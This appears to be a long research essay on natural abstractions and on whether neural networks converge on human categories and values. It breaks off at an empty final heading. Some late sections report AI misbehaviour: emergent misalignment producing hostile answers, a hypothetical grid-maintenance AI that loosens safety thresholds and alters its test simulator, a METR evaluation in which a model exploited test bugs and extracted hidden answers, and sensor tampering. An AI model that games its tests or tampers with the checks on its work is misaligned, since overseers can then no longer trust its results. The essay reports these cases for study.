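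A thin category, one that supports few predictions, is worth avoiding when the aim is prediction, but its thinness is a poor guide to whether people care about it. Knowing whether a painting is the original or a perfect copy may help very little in predicting how it looks or how long it will last, yet many people would care a great deal about the difference.

### Finding the features in the world

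Wentworth thinks starting from a list of features is backwards. In an exchange with Davis, he agreed that the world contains no ready-made features, but said it contains patterns of independence from which a learner can construct them.

On this account, the members of a cluster become independent of one another once an observer knows the cluster's summary. Weighing a few birds of the heavier species helps the observer guess the weight of the next one. But if the observer already knows the centre and spread of that species' weights, weighing another bird doesn't help. Wentworth applies the same idea to trees, whose summary is far too large to write down.

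Davis asked where the numbers come from. An AI that receives a list of paired numbers can discover that they fit a bell curve, but something must first have turned its camera's output into pairs. Wentworth replied that, roughly, the AI can look for transformations of the raw pixels that reveal patterns of independence, use the results as features, look for further patterns among them, and so on.

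This would replace the designer's list with a search judged only by prediction, which answers much of the worry from the ugly duckling theorem. Some choices remain. Someone still has to decide where to point the camera. Another commenter suspected that people are born with rules about what kinds of features to look for, and he mentioned an image-generating system whose designers built in the assumption that pictures show three-dimensional scenes. The theorems about natural latents also start from a given division of the world into parts.

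A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's work suggested that categories should reflect what an agent can get done with them. Many sounds count as the word "stop", for example, but the word is useful because people react to it, not because of what those sounds have in common. If so, an agent's categories may depend on its aims after all.

### Too many natural abstractions

Even if the world contains natural categories, it may contain more of them than designers want. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, made this objection in *Take 4* (2022). People talk about one another in many ways, each with its own basic concepts, and several of these concepts are called "human values". An economist's idea of what someone values, for instance, differs from a therapist's. An AI may not have any of these concepts if none is natural, but if one is, Steiner thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of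 them are, and they might even blend into one another.

The structure of the world would then spare designers most of their work, but would still leave them a significant share. The more similar concepts there are, the more carefully designers must choose their examples and the better they must be at telling good results from bad. One reader replied that natural abstractions need only work for a narrower goal, such as carrying out one technical task without strange side effects and then shutting down safely.

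*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a reply to *Take 4*, argues that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if more of the methods that can efficiently learn about our universe favour it, and if it has a simpler form in efficient models of the universe. AI systems should be most likely to use the most natural version of a concept.

The reply then discusses "ideal values", the part of human values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to optimise. Its author guesses, without much confidence, that the most natural concept would be a minimal summary of these values rather than the values in full. A commenter objected that this seemed to concede Steiner's point, because the AI would learn something other than what people wanted it to optimise. The author answered that the minimal summary would be a safe enough target, but didn't explain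 why.

A ranking of concepts by naturalness helps predict which concept an AI will use, but it doesn't show that its designers should want the AI to use that concept. For example, "what people say they want" might well be easier to learn than "what people would want if they were fully informed", but it would be a worse goal.

Wentworth's own view offers a better answer to Steiner. He thinks natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that no two are arbitrarily close together. If so, someone who points roughly at one has picked it out exactly. His evidence is that people learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if every slight variation in meaning were an equally good candidate. This is persuasive for "snow" and "tree" but weaker for "fair", because people can use that word together for years before an unusual case shows that they meant different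 things by it.

### Whether agreement comes from the learners

Separate learners might also agree because they are alike, not because the world has only one good set of categories. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) defends this explanation by changing one thing about a learner at a time.

Two otherwise identical systems watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the first is likely to develop a category for blue. Another system plays a game on a grid of 6 × 6 pixels. It can flip pixels between black and white, and it scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. If its program can be any length, it can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 positions. If long programs carry a penalty, it will probably develop categories for "top half" and "bottom half".

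Another system has the same eyes and the same limit on length, but it scores points for a white outer rim and a black 4 × 4 square in the middle. It will probably have categories for "rim" and "middle" but none for the two halves. The two systems differ only in their goals. According to the essay, if learners need similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals to agree, the natural abstraction hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical categories.

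A reply in the comments agreed that learners need to share most of their environment, but argued that similar senses matter less as learners become more capable. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they discovered both and now use them. The reply also argued that learners don't need similar goals, as long as their goals reward general ability. If capable, general learners with different goals failed to converge, that would count strongly against the hypothesis. Narrow learners, such as the ones in the pixel game, may use only a few of the available categories.

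Wentworth gave a similar answer to someone who thought that pressure is a natural category for a gas only because people care about large-scale properties. He said that an agent that cared about the later position of one molecule would end up with the same summary, because it couldn't track the molecules for long either. He agreed that this depends on how precisely the agent can observe the gas, so natural abstractions depend to some extent on the observer.

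Wentworth expects general intelligence to make an agent's categories depend less on its purposes. He compares a general agent to someone playing a game who learns only near the end what counts as winning. Until then, the player does best to gather information and build tools that would help with almost any aim. Such an agent would learn many categories in advance and could learn others when it needed them.

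These replies make the hypothesis more plausible but also restrict it to capable learners with broad interests. Studies of how closely real networks agree with people therefore have to account for how similar the networks' training was.

Another commenter on the pixel game suggested putting both systems on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the system whose goal concerns halves would also learn about the rim. An AI that shares a world with people similarly has good reason to learn the categories that matter to them. But it would learn those categories by observing people who have purposes, so it would not have found them without reference to human values.

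### What a designer still has to specify

Suppose the clusters in the bird data are real, and any good learner would find the same two species. This does little to help a designer who wants an AI to look after hungry birds, because the AI needs to distinguish thin birds from well-fed ones. Weight alone isn't enough, since a thin bird of the large species may weigh as much as a fat bird of the small one. The designer needs to record something else, such as body fat, and has to know that hunger matters to think of recording it.

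With richer data, the AI might find both groupings itself. The designer would then only have to indicate which one to use, which could take very little information. Picking one of 1,000 candidates takes about ten bits, so ten yes-or-no answers could be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates.

Finding questions that separate the candidates is hard. "Thin" and "hungry" may apply to exactly the same birds at the perch, so the designer would have to think of a case where they differ, such as a bird that is thin because it is ill, and know which answer to give. If the candidates form a continuum, as Steiner thinks they might, such answers can narrow the range but never reduce it to a single category.

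## Whether learning systems arrive at human categories without value labels

If the categories come from the world, networks that different teams trained on different data should grow more alike as they improve, and they should also resemble people. Several research groups have measured these resemblances. Others have looked for one intended category, such as "true", inside a network without labelling any examples of it. Most of these experiments use no human labels at some stage, but all use data that people wrote, photographed or chose, so none shows what a learner would do without human data.

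### Agreement between separately trained networks

Two networks represent the same picture with different lists of numbers, often of different lengths, so researchers can't compare the lists directly. Instead, they compare which items each network places close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two networks had in common. A score of 1 means all the neighbours match, and 0 means none do. To compare language models with vision models, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the captions to the language models and the pictures to the vision models.

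Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. Better language models also agreed more closely with vision models. The researchers proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. The agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16, meaning that they shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. The researchers left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most of the differences still to explain.

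They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the similarity it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

In theory, two events that occur together four times as often as chance would have a similarity of log 4, whether the network learned from pictures or descriptions. This requires each event to have exactly one picture and one description, which is rarely true. For example, touch can convey a shape but not its colour, and no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. The prediction roughly held in a test with colours, where networks arranged colours in much the same way whether they learned from photographs or text, and the arrangement was similar to how people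 perceive them.

Labels can't explain all of this agreement, because some of the vision models learned from unlabelled pictures. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions. The boundaries of categories such as "animal" and "vehicle" also depend little on what people care about, so agreement about them is weak evidence about happiness or harm. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could also make networks converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

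#### How much agreement remains under closer measurement

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers. With about a thousand items and lists several thousand numbers long, two unrelated sets of random lists will look somewhat similar by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well by luck.

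Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data many times so that captions no longer matched their pictures. After each shuffle, they repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceeded. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

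Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common measure, which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

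Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may include things only loosely related to it, because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more candidates in *Back into Plato's Cave*, and the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same kind of test. With more candidates, a vision model might match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption with captions about the same make of car.

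The agreement between vision and language remained stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of candidates instead of the nearest ten. These are almost the same in a collection of 1,024, so the local neighbourhood that Gröger and colleagues measured covered about 1% of the collection, which is closer to a broad category than to a fine distinction.

Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 models and found that, when they measured ability by reasoning and general knowledge, stronger recent language models agreed with vision models less closely than expected from the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. The trend partly continued when they used simpler language tests.

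It is less clear which details the networks disagree about. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes, Koepke and colleagues compared how vision and language models ordered the distances between all the pictures. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Within single classes it was 77–85%, which is higher than expected if the networks shared broad categories and differed only over the details inside them.

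These results fit Wentworth's view reasonably well for broad categories like animals and vehicles. A goal like wellbeing would need much finer agreement, because the difficult cases, such as Terri Schiavo's, involve distinctions between people or between states of the same person.

#### Whether agreement means that the category is right

Two networks can learn the same wrong category. If the army researchers in the tank story had trained two networks on their photographs, both might have learned to detect clouds instead of tanks, and their classifications would then have matched almost perfectly.

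*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. Suppose a detector responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It may be detecting horses and sometimes making mistakes, or it may be correctly detecting "horses, or cows in the dark". Either way, its responses have the same correlation with the animals. The essay argues that the similarity measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't settle such questions. If an AI pursues the category as a goal, the answer determines whether a cow in the dark counts as success.

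Even researchers who accept that networks share some structure disagree about what it is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a shared structure but rejects the Platonic account of it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably across training runs. In a linear autoencoder, a simple network, the training procedure determines whether even distances agree between runs. This supports the suggestion that learners sometimes agree because they are alike.

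### Translating between networks without matched examples

An AI might contain a human category in a form that nobody could recognise, like Bob's encrypted number. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that real networks are easier to read than this. Text encoders turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate one encoder's embeddings into another's without seeing the same passage in both forms.

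For each pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues embedded a million passages with one and a different million with the other. The translator learns to map both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back out. A separate network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to produce embeddings that this network misclassifies as real. An embedding translated into the other encoder's space and back must also end up roughly where it started, and passages that were close together must stay close. In a test on one pair of encoders, the translator failed almost completely when either of these last two requirements was dropped.

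The researchers tested the translator on new passages, in batches of 8,192. For 82–100% of passages, depending on the pair of encoders, the translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in the batch. Some encoders were built on the same underlying network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. The pairs with different underlying networks are better evidence, because without translation they matched no better than chance.

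The translations worked less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the success rate was about 1% for some pairs of models and near 100% for others. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, the rate ranged from 0 to 72%.

The translator needed no human labels or matched examples, but every encoder had learned from material that people produced. If an AI had learned from a different kind of data, there might be no common structure for the translator to use. Translation also converts the whole embedding space at once, so an engineer who translated an AI's embeddings into a more familiar form would still have to find the category they wanted.

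### Which of three pictures doesn't belong

Networks that agree with each other may still disagree with people. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind comparison in which people and vision models chose the odd one out from three pictures. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, both chose the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most of the models chose the cat because they relied more on superficial features such as texture and background colour. The researchers found systematic differences of this kind in many models, including some trained without labels.

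The researchers used human judgements to reduce the differences. The THINGS dataset contains millions of odd-one-out choices but only a few thousand images, and large models trained directly on so few images lose much of what they had learned. The researchers therefore left a pretrained model unchanged and trained a small adapter on top of it. They used the model and adapter to generate millions of human-like choices about a million other images, then trained further models on those choices.

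The retrained models' answers matched people's substantially more often, including on a new set of odd-one-out questions. In the models' internal representations, two pictures of dogs moved closer together, while an owl and a truck moved apart. The models also became better at learning a new category from a single picture and more accurate when the type of image changed.

This result is evidence against the idea that existing vision models arrive at human categories by themselves, even for value-free categories such as animals. But Wentworth could point to the improvement on other tasks. If human groupings help a model to learn new categories, they may reflect a structure in the world that the original models had missed. They may also have helped because people designed the tests around their own categories. A test where success didn't depend on human categories, such as predicting how an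 unfamiliar animal will move, would help to separate these explanations.

### Looking for truth without labels

A designer who wants to use one of a network's categories has to find it first. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a language model's category for "true" by using the fact that exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true.

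Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's activations for each version and subtracts the average for all the versions with the same answer, to remove the obvious difference between the two words. It then trains a probe to turn the activations into probabilities, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. The training minimises

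(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving both versions 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, a probe trained without correct answers was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompt with wrong answers, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the first probe's accuracy did not fall.

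The method uses no labels during training, although the models had learned from human text. For factual questions, the boundary of "true" also depends about as little on human values as that of any category. However, the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one, so the published figures use a small amount of information from the correct answers. They also describe a way to avoid this by using statements that combine two claims.

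#### Finding whatever is most prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of words. The probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. Each probability is then 0 or 1 and the two add up to 1, so the loss is zero. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor truth over the number of words, though the proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe.

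Their experiments showed that the problem occurs in practice. They gave the large language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The methods they tested had worked well on the ordinary prompts, but with the extra words their accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. K-means and a method based on the largest source of variation mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Contrast-consistent search separated the two words perfectly in many runs, but not in others that differed only in their random starting point.

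In a more realistic version, the prompt says that Alice is an expert on film reviews and gives her opinion, which Farquhar and colleagues chose at random. The methods found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations still represented that sentiment, but less prominently. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

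Removing the most prominent feature isn't a general solution either. Contrast-consistent search already begins by removing the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that this works only if the next most prominent feature is knowledge, which it may not be.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have similar trouble, because a model that predicts human writing has to represent what various people believe as well as what is true. A search for "good" would have the same problem. A model may represent what is good, what its users approve of and what a particular character would call good, and all three may satisfy the same logical rules.

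#### Letting a model label its own examples

A newer method has had more success, including with a value-laden category. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues at Anthropic and several other organisations, describes how a pretrained model can choose labels for its own training examples. The method, called internal coherence maximisation, searches for labels that the model can predict from all the others and that satisfy simple rules, such as not marking both A as better than B and B as better than A. It adds labels one at a time and keeps or rejects each according to how it affects the overall score on these two criteria.

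The researchers tested the method on checking mathematics, recognising common misconceptions and judging which of two answers is more helpful. Training on the method's labels worked as well as training on the datasets' own labels, and better than training on labels from paid crowdworkers. The team also trained a chat assistant this way. Its answers scored higher than those of a similar assistant trained with human supervision when rated by a model that Anthropic uses to compare answers.

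"Helpful" is a value-laden category, so this is better evidence about human values than the agreement over animals and vehicles. It supports the claim that a network can learn such a category from human text without anyone labeling examples of it.

Wen and colleagues also report that the method does no better than chance at finding someone's unusual preference for poems about the sun, because that preference isn't prominent in the model. This is also the main limitation of contrast-consistent search. Many people's idea of helpfulness may be prominent in a model that learned from the internet, but a designer's considered view of what an AI should pursue might not be. The researchers add that people would still have to supply a task description or a written set of principles, because the method offers only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

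### Specifying a category by its relations to others

Designers might be able to identify a less prominent category by describing how it relates to others. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) aim to give a system a built-in response to something before anyone knows how its sensors will represent it. They compare this to a young beaver that was raised in a house and built a "dam" out of household objects without being taught to.

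One test uses English text in which a picture replaces each letter. The system receives the pictures in order, without labels and with the pixels scrambled in the same way each time. It must then detect the made-up word "fnord". K-means grouped the pictures into 26 clusters, but even with the best possible matching of clusters to letters, only 29.44% of the pictures were in the right cluster. Some examples of "a" and "o" look more alike than two ways of writing "z" do. Knowing how common each letter is didn't help much, partly because "h" and "l" were almost equally common in the text.

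Pickett and colleagues instead gave the system a table of how often one letter follows another in English. For example, "h" follows "t" about 14% of the time. The system learned to classify the pictures so that the sequence of letters fitted the table. It then recognised 82.14% of handwritten letters, almost the same share as an identical network trained with labels, and distinguished "fnord" from other sequences with over 99% accuracy. When pictures of everyday things stood for the letters, such as apples for "a" and beds for "f", it detected the word with about 85% accuracy.

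The designers labelled no pictures, but the table contains a lot of information about English, and the system learned from text with the same letter frequencies as the table. The boundary between two letters also depends on human convention, though not on human values. The experiment therefore shows only that information about relations can replace labels, since the clustering still relied on human information.

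A designer might similarly describe "suffering" by what causes it, how people respond to it and what relieves it, and let an AI find the category that fits best. This would fail if two categories had nearly the same relations, as "h" and "l" had nearly the same frequency. "Suffering" and "appearing to suffer" could be such a pair, since they usually have similar effects on other people. The description would need to include a relation that distinguishes them and remains the same after the AI starts changing the world.

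### Good and bad conduct in language models

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report an accidental finding that suggests a language model may represent many kinds of bad conduct together. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave people. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

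A model trained on examples of insecure code, none of it marked as wrong, also began to behave badly in other ways. Another model showed almost none of this wider change when the users in its training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was insecure in both cases, but only in the first did the assistant seem to be deceiving someone. The first model must therefore have had some representation that connected apparent deception with other kinds of bad behaviour.

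Later work looked for that representation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations. Strengthening it produced harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them. In ordinary text, the feature was especially active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) found a direction associated with bad conduct in one retrained model. Removing that direction also reduced misbehaviour in versions of the model trained on other kinds of harmful data.

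These findings are good evidence that bad conduct can form a compact category in a language model, which counts against the idea that value-laden categories are always too irregular for a network to represent simply. They don't show that the category has the right boundary. A feature that responds to villains might miss harm caused by a well-meaning person, and it might react to a novelist who writes a convincing villain. The models had also already been trained to be helpful and avoid harm, so human judgements about values may have helped to form the category.

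Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied how much existing categories help when people do supply such judgements. An agent chose between actions described in words and received rewards based on people's ratings of them. The more an agent judged the similarity of actions as people do, the faster it learned and the fewer harmful choices it made while learning. This held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. The agents still depended on human values through the ratings, but the results suggest that a network with human-like categories would need fewer ratings, so progress on ordinary categories could also make values easier to learn.

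### Experiments that could separate the views

Turner and Yudkowsky could both accept most of these results. Yudkowsky's claim is about learners that have no information about what people want, and every network here had a good deal of it. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare networks of the same design that learned from different kinds of data:

- recordings from automatic instruments in places without people
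- recordings of people's behaviour, with all speech and writing removed
- human text.

Researchers could then give each network a few labelled examples of a category that people care about, such as distress in animals, and measure how many it needed to classify new cases correctly. If the network that had never encountered people needed about as few as the one that learned from text, this would be strong evidence that the category comes from the world itself. If recordings of people's behaviour greatly reduced the number needed, the category would seem to depend on evidence about people, as Yudkowsky thinks, even though a machine could learn it without being told what anyone values. If only the network that learned from human text could manage with a few examples, the category might depend on how people have described and argued about it.

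In some of the new cases, the usual signs would have to disagree, as when an animal is badly injured but behaves normally. Otherwise a network could succeed with a broad category and still draw the boundary in the wrong place. Researchers would also have to vary the networks' designs and goals, as in the game with black and white pixels, to learn whether any agreement came from the world or from similarities between the learners. Networks that predict the results of actions would be especially useful to study, because an AI with a goal has to make such predictions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) has begun to extend the study of convergence to such networks.

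Even this experiment would not remove every human influence, because people would still choose the instruments and where to put them. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the network might have had too little data. Researchers could partly address this by adding more data and checking whether the number of labelled examples the network needs keeps falling.

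## Which misclassifications a goal can tolerate

A learned category will almost certainly misclassify some cases, judged by the category its designers intended. An AI that has the learned category as its goal can make many of these errors without serious harm, but a single error of the wrong kind can ruin the result. The harm an error does depends mainly on what the AI does with members of the category and on how likely its search is to reach the misclassified cases.

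### False positives, false negatives and the job a category does

An AI that produces things can usually tolerate missing many good options because it needs only one, but accepting a single bad option may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose an AI feeds birds using a learned category of safe food. If it wrongly rejects sunflower seeds (a false negative), the birds eat something else, but if it wrongly accepts avocado (a false positive), it may kill them, because avocado is poisonous to many birds.

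Suppose the AI also prunes the trees and must leave any branch that has a nest on it. If it mistakes a clump of leaves for a nest, the tree keeps an extra branch, but if it fails to recognise a nest, it cuts the branch and the chicks die. When an AI has to protect the members of a category, or avoid bringing them about, false negatives are dangerous, while false positives usually only make it waste effort or miss an opportunity.

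The reversal depends partly on how the category is described. If the feeding AI had a category of poisonous food to avoid, its mistake about avocado would be a false negative. In both jobs, the dangerous error lets the AI do something its designers would have forbidden, and the less harmful error makes it hold back.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a way to judge how bad an error is. It compares an AI's results with the value people would get if nobody deployed the AI, and with the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is typically far worse. In the paper's examples, a catastrophe occurs when an AI undoes benefits that earlier human activity produced. An AI that turns down good birdseed is at worst about as useful as no AI, but one that serves avocado leaves the birds worse off than before.

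An AI might use the same category, such as "person", both to avoid harming people and to carry out their wishes. When it is trying to avoid harm, the worse error is to overlook a person, as with the cryonically suspended brain. When it is carrying out wishes, counting too many things as people may be just as bad, since the AI could then manufacture crowds of easily satisfied "programmers". Even when trying to avoid harm, an AI with limited resources might neglect a real person to protect a million things it had mistaken for people. Designers therefore can't make such a category safe for every use just by broadening or narrowing it.

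When the AI's job is clear, designers can base a rule on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false positive does harm *A* and a false negative does harm *B*, an AI that produces things should accept a candidate only when the probability that it is a true member of the category is at least *A*/(*A* + *B*). If poisoning a bird is 1,000 times as bad as withholding good food, the AI should serve only food that is at least 99.9% likely to be safe. The rule works if the AI's probabilities are right for the candidates it considers, but even a very good classifier can get those probabilities wrong.

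### A correct boundary with a misleading score

Take two equally common groups whose measurements follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on +1 and the other on −1. The log-odds that a measurement *x* comes from the first group are

log [e^(−(*x* − 1)²/2) / e^(−(*x* + 1)²/2)] = ((*x* + 1)² − (*x* − 1)²)/2 = 2*x*,

so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2*x*)). At *x* = 1, the most typical value for the group, this is 0.88. At *x* = 5 it is 0.99995. As with the three-kilogram goose, an AI that looks for the surest member of the group will pick an extreme case and prefer 5 to 1, although the group's density at 5 is e^(−8), or about 0.03%, of its peak.

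The classifier's boundary at 0 is the best possible one, and its probabilities are exact as long as every case belongs to one of the two groups. But the score only compares two explanations of a case, and at *x* = 5 both are poor. A strict threshold makes this worse. If the AI accepts only cases with a probability of at least 99.9%, it accepts only values above about 3.45. It then rejects more than 99% of the group, including all its typical members, and keeps the extremes.

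Cases at the extremes are also the most likely to be something unforeseen. Suppose that one case in 1,000 belongs to neither group, and that these cases are spread evenly between −10 and 10. They make up about 0.02% of all cases at *x* = 1, 43% at *x* = 5 and 98.5% at *x* = 6, while the classifier's confidence keeps rising.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common kind of neural network, which computes a function made of many linear pieces, is almost always highly confident about inputs far from its training data. An extra training method reduced this confidence for images without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures. But images have a limited range of pixel values, while the possible results of an AI's actions have no such limits. Designers could also try to draw a category's boundary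 closely around the known examples, as conservative concepts are meant to do.

### Errors that a search finds

A classifier that wrongly accepts only one candidate in a million would pass almost any ordinary test. Someone who checked 100,000 random candidates would have about a 90% chance of finding no false positives. But if an AI searches through a billion candidates, about a thousand of them will be false positives.

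Whether the AI chooses a false positive depends on what else it prefers. Suppose 1% of the billion candidates, or ten million, are true members. If the AI picked at random from the candidates it accepts, it would get a false positive about once in 10,000 tries. The chance would be the same if it picked the candidate that was easiest to bring about, provided that ease was unrelated to whether the classification was right. But if even one false positive is easier to bring about than every true member, an AI that searches for the easiest option will choose a false positive every time.

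False positives will often be easier to produce than true members. A true member has to meet every requirement the designers had in mind, including any that the learned category fails to check, and skipping a requirement usually saves effort. Reducing the error rate helps less than one might expect, and a very low rate is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that fewer than one candidate in a billion is a false positive, a tester would need to check about three billion random candidates and find no false positives.

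The same arithmetic explains why some errors are harmless. An AI that considers only 1,000 candidates has about a 0.1% chance of encountering a false positive. But an error can become dangerous once the AI is capable enough to reach it, even if the category hasn't changed, as with the molecular smiley-faces.

Errors in training labels show a similar contrast between random and systematic mistakes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied language models that learn mathematics by receiving a reward for answers marked as correct. When they flipped up to 30% of the marks at random, the average direction of the training updates stayed the same. In theory, flipping a fraction ε of the marks at random shrinks the expected update to (1 − 2ε) of its size without changing its direction, so flipping 30% leaves 40% of it. When they flipped the same share by a rule,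 targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the updates no longer pointed in the right direction.

Random errors push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out over many problems, but errors that follow a rule add up until the model learns the rule. A goal can therefore tolerate many random errors in its training data but much less systematic bias. The result concerns the direction of individual updates, and Wilson and colleagues call it local. It doesn't show that the finished category would be safe for a powerful search to optimise.

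### Readings and their causes

An AI has access to the world only through readings from sensors such as cameras, scales and microphones. If the world is in state *w*, the readings are *f*(*w*), and a category defined over readings gives the score *c*(*f*(*w*)). Any two states that produce the same readings get the same score, however different they are. An AI whose goal is for the scale on a bird perch to read about 30 grams could attract a bird or press on the scale with a rod.

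More data from the same source wouldn't expose these false positives, just as more pictures from ancient Greece wouldn't have settled Terri Schiavo's case. For example, "a bird is on the perch" and "the scale registers a bird" agree as long as nobody tampers with the scale. For categories that an AI must avoid, false negatives create the same problem. An AI that has to keep a room free of smoke, as judged by an alarm, could take out the alarm's battery.

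This worry underlies the objection that a picture of an object shouldn't count as the object. *Natural Categories Update* expresses optimism about explaining ordinary concepts to an AI, but it lists Goodhart's law among the problems that natural categories would not solve. It may be easy to tell an AI to make paperclips but still hard to rule out every way of making them that people would object to.

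*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

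A real but much less serious example comes from a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In some tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies. For example, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

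The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR classified these attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40), counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and it notes that task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Even so, the tests accepted many results that people would reject, and the model found them without anyone pointing them out.

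Designers could instead define the category by what causes the sensor readings. An AI that predicts its sensors well probably represents birds as well as weights, and Wentworth's plan to find concepts inside an AI would involve looking for its concept of a bird. His redundancy condition may help, because a real bird affects the scale, the camera and the microphone, and a false positive is harder to produce on all three than on the scale alone. But if the AI can still control all three easily enough, the designers still have to know which part of its model represents the bird and which represents the evidence of a bird.

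### What learning theory guarantees

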